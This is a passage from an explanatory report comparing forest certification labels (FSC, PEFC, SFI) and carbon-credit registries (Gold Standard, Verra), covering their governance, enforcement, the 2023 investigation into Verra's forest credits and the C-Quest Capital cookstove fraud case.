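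PEFC's general reply is that rules must fit local conditions. Christine de Neuville, the president of PEFC France, said in 2023 that a standard is rigid by definition, and that it made no sense to impose a single truth on all French forests while the climate was changing. This is a good argument for different rules in different places, but it does not address the NGOs' worry about how weak those rules are allowed to be.

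The national schemes also handle enforcement. In Sweden, an owner who fails to correct a major breach within three months loses the certificate, or has to leave the group that holds it. PEFC can also act against a national scheme. In 2005 it suspended a national standard for the first time, after finding that the Swiss system did not meet three PEFC requirements. It lifted the suspension in 2006, after the Swiss had taken corrective action, according to PEFC's *Caring for our forests globally*.

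The Swiss case shows that endorsement is more than a formality. But suspending a scheme affects every forest owner under it, so it is a poor way to deal with one badly behaved company. The FSC can disassociate from an entire corporate group, as it did with APP and APRIL. Both groups were on PEFC's list of stakeholder members in December 2025, and each has a vote on PEFC's international rules.

### Competing for forests and buyers

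PEFC grew quickly because endorsing a scheme brings in all of its forests at once. In May 2000 it endorsed its first three schemes, from Finland, Sweden and Norway, which added 18 million hectares. When it endorsed a Canadian standard in 2005, it passed 100 million hectares and became the largest forest label in the world.

| Certified forest | Area | Date |
|---|---|---|
| PEFC | 296 million hectares | December 2025 |
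| FSC | 171 million hectares | 2025 |
| Both labels at once | About 60 million hectares | 2024 |
| At least one of the two | Just under 400 million hectares | 2024 |

Textile Exchange's *Forest programs in 2024 (million hectares) and share of total forest area* estimated that 9.7% of the world's forest had at least one label and about 1.5% had both. The two figures for 2024 are these percentages converted to hectares, based on about 4 billion hectares of forest worldwide. The overlap was larger in mid-2020, at about 95 million hectares, according to PEFC (2021), which agreed the figure with the FSC.

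PEFC has the larger certified area, but the FSC has more certificates among the companies that process and sell wood. In 2025 the FSC had 68,037 of these chain-of-custody certificates, nearly five times PEFC's 13,977. PEFC's area has fallen from 309 million hectares in December 2018, while the FSC's grew by 7.4% in 2025.

Södra's payments help explain why some owners have both labels. It paid 10 kronor per cubic metre for wood with either label and 20 for wood with both. Since the FSC and PEFC labels earned the same premium, an owner who wanted only one certificate had a financial incentive to choose the cheaper one.

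Large forest owners can also give up FSC certification. In 2024 the German state of Hesse decided to withdraw more than 340,000 hectares of state forest from it, according to *Indicator sustainable forestry*, published by Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt.

### Did the two labels push each other up?

The best evidence on strictness comes from the United States, where the FSC competes with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). The American Forest & Paper Association, the industry's national association, founded the SFI as a friendlier alternative to the FSC, and PEFC later endorsed it. The SFI now covers 145 million hectares in Canada and the United States, 49% of PEFC's certified area, so it matters more than any other scheme in judging whether PEFC is weaker than the FSC.

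Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, compared the written rules of the SFI and FSC US on 48 social and environmental issues between 2008 and 2016. They noticed that earlier researchers had disagreed partly because they used "strict" to mean different things. They therefore distinguished the range of issues a standard covers from its prescriptiveness, meaning how far it sets mandatory, specific requirements on those issues.

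The two standards covered much the same issues throughout, and both became more prescriptive. But the FSC's prescriptiveness rose faster, so the gap widened, a pattern that Judge-Lord and colleagues call "upwardly divergent". The FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of the SFI's may even have benefited them. The difference is clear from some of the rules they compared:

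| Issue | FSC US | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous peoples | Free, prior and informed consent, on public and private land | A written commitment to respect their rights |
| Converting forest to other uses | A ban, with narrow exceptions that benefit conservation | No specific policy |
| Old-growth forest | Normally mapped for conservation, with only restoration work allowed on public land | Support for conservation programmes, but no duty to identify or restore it |
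| Threatened species | Owners must survey for vulnerable species or assume they are present | Protection at known sites |

In the United States, the industry's standard had weaker written requirements than the FSC's, and the gap widened even as the industry's standard improved. Competition did not cause a race to the bottom, at least until 2016, but it is less clear whether it caused the improvement. For example, both schemes began to regulate carbon emissions in 2010, but Judge-Lord and colleagues could not tell whether one had reacted to the other or both had responded to something else. Their study also leaves out auditing and enforcement, and weaknesses there can make strict requirements ineffective.

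PEFC's strictness varies by country, so it is not weaker than the FSC everywhere. In Britain the two labels have used the same forest management standard. In France, PEFC's 2025 rules ban chemical weedkillers, lower the size limit for clear-cuts and require owners to keep more old and dead trees. The FSC also tightened its French rules that year. But in 2024 Michael Berger, PEFC's chief executive, told members that the organisation had not changed much in 25 years, and the minutes list "outdated standards" among his examples.

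### Little effect in Sweden from either label

In a study published in 2018, three researchers, two of them in Gothenburg, tested whether FSC and PEFC certification changed what happened in Swedish forests. They used records from the Swedish Forest Agency, whose inspectors visit randomly chosen plots before and after felling, and telephoned the owners to ask whether they had a certificate. They then compared certified plots with uncertified ones that were similar in soil, size, location and type of owner. Separate survey data showed how much forest owners set aside for conservation.

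These are the averages before any adjustment for such differences:

| Outcome | Certified | Uncertified | Labels' requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plots that lost some important habitat | 62% | 66% | None lost |
| Trees left per hectare | 9.4 | 7.9 | At least 10 |
| High stumps left per hectare, as habitat | 1.7 | 1.3 | At least 3 |
| Forest set aside for conservation | 9.6% | 7.3% | At least 5% |

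Certified owners did slightly better on every measure, but the researchers found no reliable effect of certification after accounting for other differences between the groups. They also found no significant difference between the labels. Habitat loss was more common on the 53 plots with only an FSC certificate (76%) than on the 75 with only a PEFC certificate (56%), but the samples are small enough that chance could explain the gap.

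The results apply to small private owners and to trees felled up to 2011. The researchers left out large companies because all the major ones had FSC certificates, so there was nothing to compare them with. The two Swedish standards were very similar and overlapped with the country's forestry law, so the study cannot show whether the FSC's stricter American rules achieve more.

The researchers recommended tighter standards and stronger enforcement. Enforcement looks more urgent, since about six in ten certified plots had lost habitat that the existing rules required owners to keep.

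## Gold Standard: a carbon label started by WWF

Ten years after WWF helped found the FSC, it helped start Gold Standard, a label for carbon credits. The credits came from the Clean Development Mechanism, part of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The mechanism let rich countries meet some of their emissions targets by paying for projects in developing countries, such as wind farms. These projects were supposed to cut emissions and support sustainable development. WWF and other NGOs created Gold Standard to make sure they did both, according to *About Gold Standard* (2015), a profile by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

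According to the Carbon Offset Guide, WWF led the work on the label with HELIO International and SouthSouthNorth. The three organizations launched it in 2003, after two years of consulting governments, NGOs and private-sector specialists from more than 40 countries.

At first the United Nations issued the credits, and Gold Standard only labelled those from projects that met its extra requirements. In 2006 it launched a standard for the voluntary market, where companies buy credits by choice rather than to meet a legal target. The UN did not approve these projects, so Gold Standard had to approve them and their counting methods and issue the credits itself. It also set up a registry, which the company APX ran. In 2017 it reorganised its rules as Gold Standard for the Global Goals, a reference to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

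### Which projects qualify

In an early overview, WWF wrote that the label's projects used renewable energy or saved energy, involved local people in their design, and brought demonstrable benefits for development. Gold Standard has since admitted many other types of project, including tree planting and farming.

Gold Standard still excludes avoided deforestation, often called REDD+, in which a project earns credits for protecting a forest that someone might otherwise have cleared. Gold Standard's *The importance of trust in the carbon market* explains that a defensible baseline for how much forest would have disappeared is very difficult to set, and that protecting one forest may cause people to cut down trees elsewhere. Gold Standard made this decision more than a decade before the *Guardian* and other newspapers published a series questioning such credits.

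The exclusion avoids one kind of baseline that is notoriously hard to estimate, but other projects have uncertain baselines too. For example, a project that hands out efficient cookstoves must estimate how much wood families would have burned in their old stoves.

Developers must consult local people before Gold Standard's first review of a project. According to Gold Standard's *Consultations*, every project must also contribute to at least three of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, such as clean water and gender equality. These requirements reflect the founders' interest in development, but they do not make the count of tonnes of carbon more accurate. For example, a cookstove project can reduce a family's exposure to smoke and still receive more credits than its emissions cuts justify.

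Developers can also request exceptions to the rules, and they did so 245 times between January 2025 and March 2026, according to Gold Standard's *Standards Setting Workplan 2026* (2026). Gold Standard publishes most of its decisions, so outsiders can check whether the exceptions are weakening the standard.

### How the NGOs lost their formal power

NGOs once had a strong position in Gold Standard's governance. Under its pre-2017 rules, set out in an annex to its standard, at least half of the board had to come from its network of NGO supporters, which meant a majority of at least four of the seven members. The board could also require a majority vote of the supporters when it was considering a significant change to the standard's scope. More than 80 NGOs belonged to the network, and joining was free.

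The supporters could not demand a vote, because only the board could call one. But people from the network held most of the board's seats, so NGOs were in a stronger position than in the FSC, where the environmental chamber has a third of the votes.

When Gold Standard reorganised in June 2017, it added a note to the annex saying that the target for board seats and the provision for an NGO vote were out of date. Its current description of its structure, *Governance*, gives the board responsibility for strategy and finances but does not state who appoints board members. The board elects its own chair, and in September 2023 it elected Yannick Glemarec for four years. Its members have included an executive from the food company Danone.

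A technical advisory committee has made most decisions about rules. Under Gold Standard's *Terms of Reference* (2024), it has six to twelve unpaid experts, who approve new standards and changes to existing ones. The committee tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by majority. A change of scope first needs the board's approval in principle and then, if the committee cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority of the committee's members. Gold Standard's website now also lists a Technical Review Panel of independent experts that approves its documents.

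Existing members of the advisory committee must unanimously approve new ones, so a single member can keep a newcomer out, and neither companies nor NGOs can fill the committee with their own candidates. The terms call for a fair mix of stakeholder groups. Affiliation with an NGO supporter is "an asset but not a condition", and members serve in a personal capacity rather than as delegates.

The NGO supporters' remaining rights are consultative. Gold Standard's *NGO Supporters* explains that developers email supporters that have expressed an interest in the relevant type of project and region. Supporters can also propose changes to the rules and, like anyone else, submit complaints. Gold Standard doesn't mention a vote either in this description or in one from October 2025, which gives the network's role as "advocacy and regional support".

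WWF helped to found both the FSC and Gold Standard, but only the FSC still gives environmental groups a veto. NGOs can therefore help to found a standard-setter and later lose their power over it. The FSC's chambers are hard to abolish because every chamber would have to agree, whereas Gold Standard's NGO supporters had no such protection.

Their loss of power is less worrying because looser rules did not follow. Gold Standard has kept its ban on avoided deforestation projects, and in December 2025 it released requirements to align its methods with the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Developers must now set their baselines below the emissions expected under business as usual, which reduces the number of credits a project can earn. An industry that controlled the rules would have little reason to want fewer credits unless buyers insisted. Buyer demand may be part of the reason for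 the change, since Gold Standard's workplan lists the Paris requirements under "market driven standard development".

### From audit to credit

A project goes through these steps:

1. The developer consults local people and submits the project for a preliminary review.

2. The developer hires an auditor to validate the design. In April 2026 there were 28 approved auditing bodies to choose from.

3. Gold Standard checks that the documents are complete and assigns an expert reviewer from its own roster. Anyone can comment on the project for two weeks.

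4. The reviewer lists errors and unclear points, and the developer and auditor must resolve all of them. There is no limit on the number of rounds.

5. The auditor decides whether to certify the project, and Gold Standard registers the outcome.

6. Once the project is running, an auditor verifies its results. These go through a similar review before Gold Standard issues credits.

Until December 2024, a certification company called SustainCERT made the final decision after the auditor had reported. Now the auditor makes it, and the developer chooses and hires the auditor. Gold Standard says the change is meant to make certification more efficient, and has promised closer oversight of auditors. The expert reviewer also provides some protection, because Gold Standard appoints the reviewer rather than the developer doing so.

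Complaints about a project also start with the auditor. Under Gold Standard's (2024) procedure, anyone who thinks a project breaks the rules must first use the auditor's own appeals process, even if they believe the auditor overlooked the problem.

Gold Standard itself handles complaints about its rules, its staff or an auditor's performance. It has 30 days to decide whether a complaint is eligible. It then publishes the complaint and flags any project concerned in the registry. Its staff investigate for up to 90 days, with an independent reviewer, and the technical committee or a panel it appoints must approve the findings. The process lasts about eight months if every step takes its full time. Complainants can appeal only with material evidence that the investigation did not consider.

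Gold Standard deregisters a project that fails to correct a breach in a reasonable time. According to Gold Standard's *Grievances & Deregistration*, the project can then no longer issue or trade credits. In practice Gold Standard prefers correction, and it says the process exists "to support and improve" rather than to punish. After allegations in 2015 of violence and land conflict at a project in Uganda, it commissioned an independent review, then required the developer to train staff, work through land disputes and limit its use of chemicals.

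Gold Standard has also dealt with credits issued in error, but it still had no detailed general procedure for them in March 2026, 23 years after its founding, when it published a draft of one. The draft, *Requirements and Procedures for over or erroneous Issuance in Certified Products* (2026), covers both mistakes by individual projects and faults in a counting method. It excludes forestry and other land-use projects, which have separate rules on shortfalls. The April 2026 workplan still listed the final version as forthcoming.

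### Too many credits for clean water

Gold Standard's most revealing case involved projects that supply safe drinking water. People without clean water may boil their water over a wood fire. If a project drills a borehole or hands out filters, they can stop boiling it, and the project earns credits for the emissions avoided. The number of credits depends partly on how much wood people would otherwise have burned.

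In January 2020 the Danish newspaper *Politiken* reported findings about how people had used the stoves in a Gold Standard cookstove project. These findings conflicted with the project's official results, which an auditor had verified. Gold Standard was already planning a review of its cookstove and water projects, and it included the newspaper's findings in that review. Gold Standard's *Observations of cookstove project GS824 in Politiken "Climate Deceived" series* (2020) reports that the review identified about 15 outliers among more than 300 projects but found the cookstove results credible overall. The water projects, however, raised "significant concerns of overestimation".

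The chair of the technical committee then filed a formal complaint, which allowed Gold Standard to act on all its water projects at once. It brought in the consultancy Berkeley Air Monitoring Group, supervised by committee members without conflicts of interest. The consultants compared case studies with published research and found that the projects' figures were too high, especially for boreholes. But Gold Standard (2021) reported no evidence that developers had failed to follow the approved methods, and the rules had allowed the inflated figures.

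Many developers objected that field conditions do not always match those in academic studies. The objection had some basis, since the investigation did not examine each of the 200 or more projects and Covid had restricted travel. Gold Standard still adopted the consultants' estimates as reference values until it could revise the method.

Projects with higher baselines could still receive credits, but only if other Gold Standard credits were retired to cover the difference. For example, if a project's old baseline gave it 10,000 credits and the reference values supported only 7,000, it could receive all 10,000 once 3,000 credits from elsewhere were retired. Gold Standard also promised to retire credits itself to cover possible excess from earlier years, and later said it had done so.

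This was costly enforcement against a whole category of projects, and Gold Standard started it without waiting for proof that any developer had cheated. But neither its 2021 statement nor its later account gives the number of credits it retired, so readers cannot tell whether it retired enough. The remedy also works only if the replacement credits were sound, and studies of Gold Standard's cookstove credits have given more reason to question that.

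It is also unclear how much of the discovery was Gold Standard's own. The 2021 statement attributes it to routine quality control and does not mention *Politiken*. In 2016, Stanford researchers led by Amy Pickering had already challenged figures for water projects by publishing their own estimates of how many people were using carbon-financed water filters in Kenya. These differed from the rates behind the credits that Gold Standard had issued.

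### Strict rules and market share

Gold Standard's ban on avoided deforestation left those projects, and the income from certifying them, to programmes such as Verra's. Its founders hoped higher prices would partly compensate, and WWF advertised in an early overview that Gold Standard credits "can fetch premium prices". A developer may accept stricter rules and fewer credits if buyers pay more for each credit.

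Gold Standard has still grown. It had 1,100 projects in more than 70 countries by 2015, and a later, undated profile, Impact Europe's *Gold Standard*, lists 3,417 projects in over 100 countries and cumulative emissions reductions of more than 304 million tonnes. The number of water projects was rising quickly when Gold Standard found the fault in their method, and that growth increased the potential error.

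Gold Standard has also moved beyond wind farms and energy saving. In 2025 it published methods for lifts that recover energy and for capturing methane from cattle, and consulted on methods for avoiding aircraft contrails and closing coal plants early. Each method requires a new baseline estimate, such as when a coal plant's owner would have closed it anyway.

Strict rules can also give a carbon label access to a market. In January 2026 Gold Standard gained full approval, with certain exclusions, to supply credits for 2027–2029 to CORSIA, the UN aviation agency's offsetting scheme for airlines. To qualify, it had to change its rules, including those on insurance for credits.

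## Verra: a carbon registry founded by business groups

Verra issues more voluntary carbon credits than any other body. It grew out of an initiative by Mark Kenber, an environmental economist who had helped set up Gold Standard. In 2004 Kenber joined The Climate Group, a British non-profit that presented climate action as an opportunity. More than a dozen voluntary carbon standards were emerging, and he asked NGOs, academics and industry groups whether they wanted common rules. According to Verra's own history, they wanted them but nobody knew what the rules should be.

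The Climate Group was too small to run the project alone, so Kenber turned to the International Emissions Trading Association (IETA) for the views of the companies most likely to use credits. IETA gave the job to Edwin Aalders, a forester who had helped set up the FSC. It also brought in the World Economic Forum and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development for their contacts. All four bodies published the first version of the Voluntary Carbon Standard in March 2006, according to Offset Guide's *Understanding Carbon Credits*. But in a later profile, Verra names only three founding partners and says the World Business Council joined soon after.

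By March 2007 the project had become a formal association with a board of directors. It later changed "Voluntary" in the standard's name to "Verified", and renamed itself Verra in 2018.

### Less bureaucracy, and room for forests

The founders wanted a cheaper and faster alternative to the UN's Clean Development Mechanism. Kenneth Newcombe, who had started the World Bank's first carbon funds and sat on the new standard's steering committee, complained of the UN system's "torturous delays" and needless steps. Kenber wanted the standard to be at least as rigorous as the UN's, with much less bureaucracy.

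He also wanted a minimum standard that stricter labels could build on. Gold Standard, for instance, could have added its local development requirements to Verra's rules for counting carbon. This helps explain why the Verified Carbon Standard still does not require projects to have social or environmental benefits beyond the carbon.

The UN system and an early draft of the new standard both excluded avoided deforestation. Toby Janson-Smith, who managed a separate standard for forest and community projects, set out to change this. Kenber told him the main obstacle was permanence, since a forest that earns credits today may burn down in ten years.

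Janson-Smith's group proposed a shared reserve called a buffer pool. Each project contributes some of its credits, and riskier projects contribute more. If a fire releases carbon for which a project has already received credits, the standard-setter cancels the same number of credits from the pool. This insures buyers against later losses, but it doesn't correct a baseline that was set too high. Kenber recalls that many people also doubted whether anyone could set a credible baseline for a forest.

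The board voted by a majority of more than two thirds to admit forestry and farming projects. This decision later caused Verra more trouble than any other, but it was not simply a concession to industry, because two large environmental NGOs, Conservation International and The Nature Conservancy, supported the idea.

Certifying projects to avoid deforestation was good for Verra's business. By early 2023, Verra was approving three in four voluntary credits, and avoided deforestation made up at least 30% of credits on sale worldwide, according to SourceMaterial's *The Carbon Con* (2023). Axel Michaelowa, a climate policy researcher at the University of Zurich, told the journalists that Gold Standard's refusal to certify such projects had helped Verra corner the market.

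### A board that chooses its own members

Kenber did not want companies to dominate the standard, and companies did not want NGOs to dominate it. He says that no sector could hold more than 25% of the seats on the steering committee, that votes needed a two-thirds majority, and that this arrangement carried over to the board.

The articles on the board in Verra's March 2024 bylaws contain neither rule (Verra, 2024). Verra has no members. Its board has between three and fifteen directors, who elect their own successors and take most decisions by a simple majority of those present. On a board of fifteen, eight directors make a quorum, and five of those eight can carry such a decision. The directors must consider diversity of background and experience when filling seats, but no seats are reserved for NGOs or affected communities. A cap on each sector may still exist as an internal policy, but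 the board could presumably drop it without anyone else's approval.

Several directors have come from the carbon business. Marc Stuart, who has served since the board's first days, co-founded the project developer EcoSecurities. He succeeded Ken Markowitz, a climate lawyer, as chair, according to ESG Post's *Marc Stuart appointed Chair of Verra's Board of Directors*. The bylaws limit directors to three consecutive three-year terms, so Stuart's earlier service apparently does not count toward the limit. Newer directors have more varied backgrounds. Derek Walker, who joined in January 2026, held senior posts at the Environmental Defense Fund, an NGO, according to Verra. Another new director is a political risk consultant.

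Verra's *Board of Directors* page states that directors do not advocate for any one project or programme. This should stop a director from lobbying for a particular forest project, but it would not stop them from supporting a general rule that earns the project more credits.

Verra's advisory groups have less power than Gold Standard's technical committee, which approves new rules. Under the bylaws, Verra's committees offer advice but "do not make decisions on behalf of Verra", and its managers can choose who sits on them. One group, on digital monitoring of projects, includes people from the World Bank's forest carbon fund and from Xpansiv, which runs a carbon exchange (Verra's *Advisory Groups Committees* page). NGOs can join such groups, but they cannot block a decision as the FSC's environmental chamber can.

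### How a methodology gets approved

Verra's founders left it to others to write the first methodologies, the rulebooks for each type of project. Anyone, including a company that planned to use the methodology, could propose one and receive a royalty if Verra approved it. Newcombe says the royalty compensated authors for long and difficult work.

The author submits a draft methodology, which Verra's experts review first and an outside auditing body reviews second. Verra then invites public comments. Its staff weigh these comments, looking for views that most experts share, and may ask for several rounds of changes. Verra then accepts the methodology, rejects it or puts it on hold.

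VM0015, one of Verra's most used forest methodologies, took this route. It covers unplanned deforestation, such as clearing by small farmers. In methods of this kind, the developer starts with maps of past clearing in the surrounding region and identifies the causes, such as charcoal making or illegal logging. The developer then sets the baseline by using a computer model to predict how much of the project's forest people would clear without the project.

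Accounts of who wrote VM0015 differ. Verra credits three Brazilian NGOs and a Brazilian state government, with support from a World Bank fund. SourceMaterial reports that Lucio Pedroni, who runs a carbon consultancy, proposed it in 2008. Both accounts may be right if Pedroni drafted it for the groups Verra credits.

Two outside bodies, Bureau Veritas and the Rainforest Alliance, assessed the text. Kyle Holland, an auditor who reviewed it for Verra, warned that the model would "grossly overestimate deforestation" and suggested an amendment. The final version let developers use either his amendment or the original.

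The choice of model could greatly change how many credits a developer gets. Suppose, hypothetically, that people clear 400 hectares of a project's forest. The developer gets credits for saving 600 hectares if the original model had predicted 1,000 hectares of clearing, but for only 200 if the amended model had predicted 600. Few developers would therefore volunteer for the lower baseline.

Verra approved VM0015 in 2012. In Guatemala, the Conservation Coast project has used it to fund the protection of more than 600,000 hectares of forest, partly by training farmers and paying them directly. Verra expects the project to keep more than 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere over its lifetime.

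The review found the flaw in VM0015, but Verra let developers decide whether to correct it. More NGO influence would not necessarily have helped. An NGO with a vote might have objected, but the NGOs that helped write the method had an interest in seeing it approved.

Some authors later advised Verra on replacing their own methodologies. Climate Focus, a consultancy that helped write another forest methodology, VM0007, received at least $1 million in licence fees for it. Its founder, Charlotte Streck, joined a stakeholder group on revising the forest rules, and Pedroni joined an advisory group. Streck said much of the profit went to non-profit purposes. She and Pedroni acknowledged that some users had exploited the rules. It makes sense to consult the people who know a method best, but they should not be the main judges of its replacement if they earn money from the old one.

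### The 2023 investigation

On 18 January 2023 *The Guardian*, the German weekly *Die Zeit* and SourceMaterial, a non-profit newsroom, published a nine-month investigation into Verra's forest credits. The journalists used estimates of avoided deforestation from two academic studies to work out how many credits each project should have received, then compared the results with Verra's registry. They judged that only 5.5 million of 95 million credits represented real reductions. Carbon Brief's *Cropped 25 January 2023* (2023) noted that the story, with its headline claim that over 90% of the credits were "worthless", quickly gained international attention.

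The journalists also reported that South Pole, the developer of the Kariba project in Zimbabwe, had raised its estimate of the emissions the project would prevent from 52 million tonnes to 197 million. South Pole said it had adapted Verra's model to be more cautious, and that Verra had made it redo the calculation. Verra declined to comment. If South Pole's account is right, a rule meant to stop developers from adjusting the method in their own favour also stopped South Pole from using a lower estimate.

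In Peru, Verra warned a developer that it could not exclude areas where nut harvesters had cut down trees. A few days later, the developer and its auditor agreed to take no further action, and Verra left the number of credits unchanged. Verra told the journalists that its warning had been based on a "miscommunication".

Verra immediately rejected the main finding. In its first response, it objected that the studies compared each project with a "synthetic control", a statistical blend of other areas chosen to resemble the project, which it said can miss local threats that put one forest at unusual risk. David Antonioli, Verra's chief executive, had conceded to the journalists that a baseline describes something that never happened and that "there's a leap of faith".

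On 31 January, Verra published a longer rebuttal, *Patently Unreliable* (2023), which criticised the journalists for using an unpublished method and neglecting a more favourable study from Cambridge. Of 12 Brazilian projects that both groups of researchers had assessed, the Cambridge team found less deforestation in 92%, while one of the other studies found less deforestation or degradation in only 33%.

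That disagreement about how often the projects worked does not settle how many credits they deserved, because a project can slow deforestation and still receive several times too many. The objection that the journalists used unpublished work has also weakened. The Conversation's *Worthless forest carbon offsets risk exacerbating climate change* reports that the research they relied on most later passed peer review and appeared in *Science*.

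Verra's view of past credits may matter more for its record as an enforcer. Its spokesman, Steve Zwick, said Verra could not rescind credits if developers had followed the rules at the time. If people thought a project had received too many, he said, "that should be a market decision". Gold Standard had taken the opposite view of its water projects and promised to retire credits even though it had no evidence of broken rules.

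On 22 May 2023, four months after the investigation, Verra (2023) announced that Antonioli would step down after almost 15 years. He left the post on 16 June and became a consultant to the board. The timing suggests a link with the crisis but does not prove one. Verra then had an interim chief executive for more than a year, until the board picked one of its own members, Mandy Rambharos, according to Carbon Pulse's *Verra's board of directors appoints one of its members as new CEO* (2024). She took over in August 2024.

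Verra also moved forest projects towards a single new methodology, VM0048, which it had started work on in 2019, before the investigation. Under the older rules, each developer made its own deforestation forecast. VM0048 starts from deforestation data for a whole jurisdiction, such as a country or province, and allocates a share to each project. If a province is likely to lose 10,000 hectares of forest, ten projects there should no longer be able to claim to have saved 5,000 hectares each.

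This leaves developers less room to choose a favourable model, though the forecast for the jurisdiction can still be wrong. Verra has also shortened the interval between baseline reviews from ten years to six in most countries, so an inflated baseline should generate excess credits for less time.

### C-Quest Capital and the falsified surveys

The developers in the forest dispute had mostly followed the rules, but a case involving cookstoves tested whether Verra could catch a developer who broke them.

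Newcombe had founded C-Quest Capital in 2008, while he was on Verra's board. The company distributed efficient stoves in Africa, Asia and Central America, and earned credits for the firewood families saved. In 2020 Verra adopted a cookstove methodology that Newcombe and his colleagues had written. According to the indictment, Newcombe favoured it because he believed it would earn C-Quest more credits than existing methods (quoted in *Conflicts of interest and Verra's cancellation*, on the critical blog reddmonitor, 2024).

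The number of credits depended on surveys of how many stoves people still used and how much fuel the stoves saved. Prosecutors allege that in August 2021, surveys in Malawi and Zambia showed only about half the expected savings. They say Newcombe called this "a disaster for us", and that he and two other executives agreed to alter the results and have someone from outside the company fill in false forms. Staff also allegedly repaired or rebuilt stoves in the survey samples before reporting them as working. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York published the allegations in *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*, which does not name the registry.

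Verra learned of the problem from C-Quest. According to the company, its new managers reviewed its records and reported their findings to Verra and the American authorities. Newcombe had resigned from Verra's board at the end of 2023. In June 2024 Verra suspended the projects and started its own review, according to its *C-Quest Capital Statement*. Independent auditors had been checking projects throughout, but the developer chose and paid them, and they too received false information, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), a civil suit by the US commodities regulator, the CFTC.

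In October 2024 Verra published results for 22 of the 26 registered projects. They had received 5,004,915 credits too many, nearly a third of the total:

| Project | Credits issued | Excess credits | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi, second project | 4,444,642 | 2,035,142 | 46% |
| Malawi, first project | 2,803,221 | 1,307,556 | 47% |
| Zimbabwe, first project | 1,249,487 | 471,945 | 38% |
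| Tanzania, first project | 1,041,714 | 104,173 | 10% |
| Mozambique, second project | 49,437 | 638 | 1% |
| All 22 projects | 15,825,619 | 5,004,915 | 32% |

Two projects in Malawi accounted for two thirds of the excess. Verra required C-Quest to compensate for the full excess, and the company had 5,004,915 credits cancelled. C-Quest had said it would use credits it still held for this, so customers could keep the ones they had bought. Verra then lifted its hold on the 22 projects.

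This was a substantial penalty, and Verra imposed it within four months. But reddmonitor points out that Verra did not explain how it calculated the corrected figures. If Verra only replaced false survey data with true data, the figures still depend on a methodology that C-Quest wrote.

C-Quest avoided criminal charges because it had reported itself and cooperated. Its former chief operating officer, Jason Steele, pleaded guilty. Newcombe and Tridip Goswami, the former head of carbon accounting, deny the charges against them. The company and Steele also settled with the commodities regulator, according to Bracewell's *CFTC DOJ and SEC Announce Landmark Prosecutions Alleging Fraud* (2025).

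A judge delayed the trial in December 2024 because of Newcombe's health, according to Carbon Pulse's *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial* (2024). In August 2025, Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Next Newcombe hearing set for 2026 due to former CEO's health* (2025) reported that the next hearing was set for 2026.

Rambharos has defended Newcombe's place on the board as "not inappropriate", arguing that directors must follow the same rules as everyone else. But a director has a conflict of interest when he helps oversee the organisation that approves his company's methodology and issues its credits, even if he never asks for a favour. Adriaan Korthuis of Climate Focus said Newcombe should have left much earlier, though he thought Verra had probably benefited from Newcombe's knowledge and contacts.

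Verra says it had begun to tighten its controls before it heard about C-Quest. The board reviewed its policy on conflicts of interest. In January 2024 Verra created a post to manage auditors' performance, with ways to sanction them, and in April it set up a team to check that its own staff follow the rules.

### Rice in China, and enforcement since

Verra also rejected 37 rice-farming projects in China and imposed "significant sanctions" on the organisations involved, according to Holder's *Rigorous quality control*. Rice projects earn credits by changing how farmers manage flooded fields, which emit methane. Verra presented the decision as evidence that its registry is a mark of quality. It also issued formal findings against the four auditing bodies that had checked the projects, which could lead to their suspension.

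The action against auditors may do more than the cancellation of credits to counter auditors' incentive to please developers, because an auditor that loses Verra's approval loses a whole line of business, while a developer can replace a rejected project with another one.

Verra's usual tool is a quality control review. During a review, Verra stops issuing credits to the project and freezes those the developer still holds, according to its *FAQs for Review Procedures*. The freeze gives the developer a reason to cooperate, but a developer who has already sold most of the credits has less to lose.

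Suspensions do not always last. By mid-2026 Verra had recertified a disputed project in Kenya for the second time, over the objections of Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples (*Controversial carbon credits scheme in Kenya re-certified by Verra*). Verra has also returned to crediting rice projects. In October 2026 it approved the first credits under its own rice methodology, for a project in India credited with avoiding over 210,000 tonnes of emissions (Food Online's *Verra Approves First Credits Under Rice Methodology*).

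## Whose carbon credits held up better: Verra's or Gold Standard's

Researchers have tested particular types of project, but no study has compared a representative sample of each registry's credits, so there is no single figure for how much better one registry's credits are than the other's. Verra's forest credits did badly. So did cookstove credits, and Gold Standard says it certifies most of the cookstove projects in the voluntary market. Gold Standard wrote the method that the main cookstove study found most accurate, but hardly any credits had come from that method when the researchers chose their projects.

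### Measuring what a project saved

Researchers estimate how much forest a project saved by comparing it with a control area, meaning similar forest without a carbon project. Here is an invented example:

| | Hectares |
|---|---|
| Loss predicted by the project's baseline | 1,000 |
| Actual loss in the control area | 900 |
| Actual loss in the project's forest | 850 |
| Saving the project claims (1,000 − 850) | 150 |
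| Real saving (900 − 850) | 50 |

The project slowed the clearing, but if every hectare holds the same amount of carbon, only a third of its credits represent emissions it avoided.

Small errors in the control area matter a lot. If people had cleared 950 hectares there instead of 900, the project's real saving would have doubled to 100 hectares. Much of the dispute over forest credits is therefore about how researchers choose control areas.

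### Verra's forest credits

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 Verra projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. The 2023 press investigation relied most on this study. Some projects protect several separate areas, so the researchers had 31 sites. For each site, they built a synthetic control from areas that had faced similar pressure from clearing and checked it against the site's history before the project began. They excluded five sites where the match was poor.

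In the preprint of the *Science* paper, only six of the remaining 26 sites showed evidence of reduced deforestation. These included half of the Peruvian sites but none in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania or Zambia.

For 18 projects, the researchers could also compare their results with the developers' baselines. The developers had expected to earn up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the researchers found reductions to match only 5.5 million of these, about 6%. That percentage is slightly harsh, because the projects had issued only 62 million credits by November 2021. The reductions matched about 9% of the credits issued.

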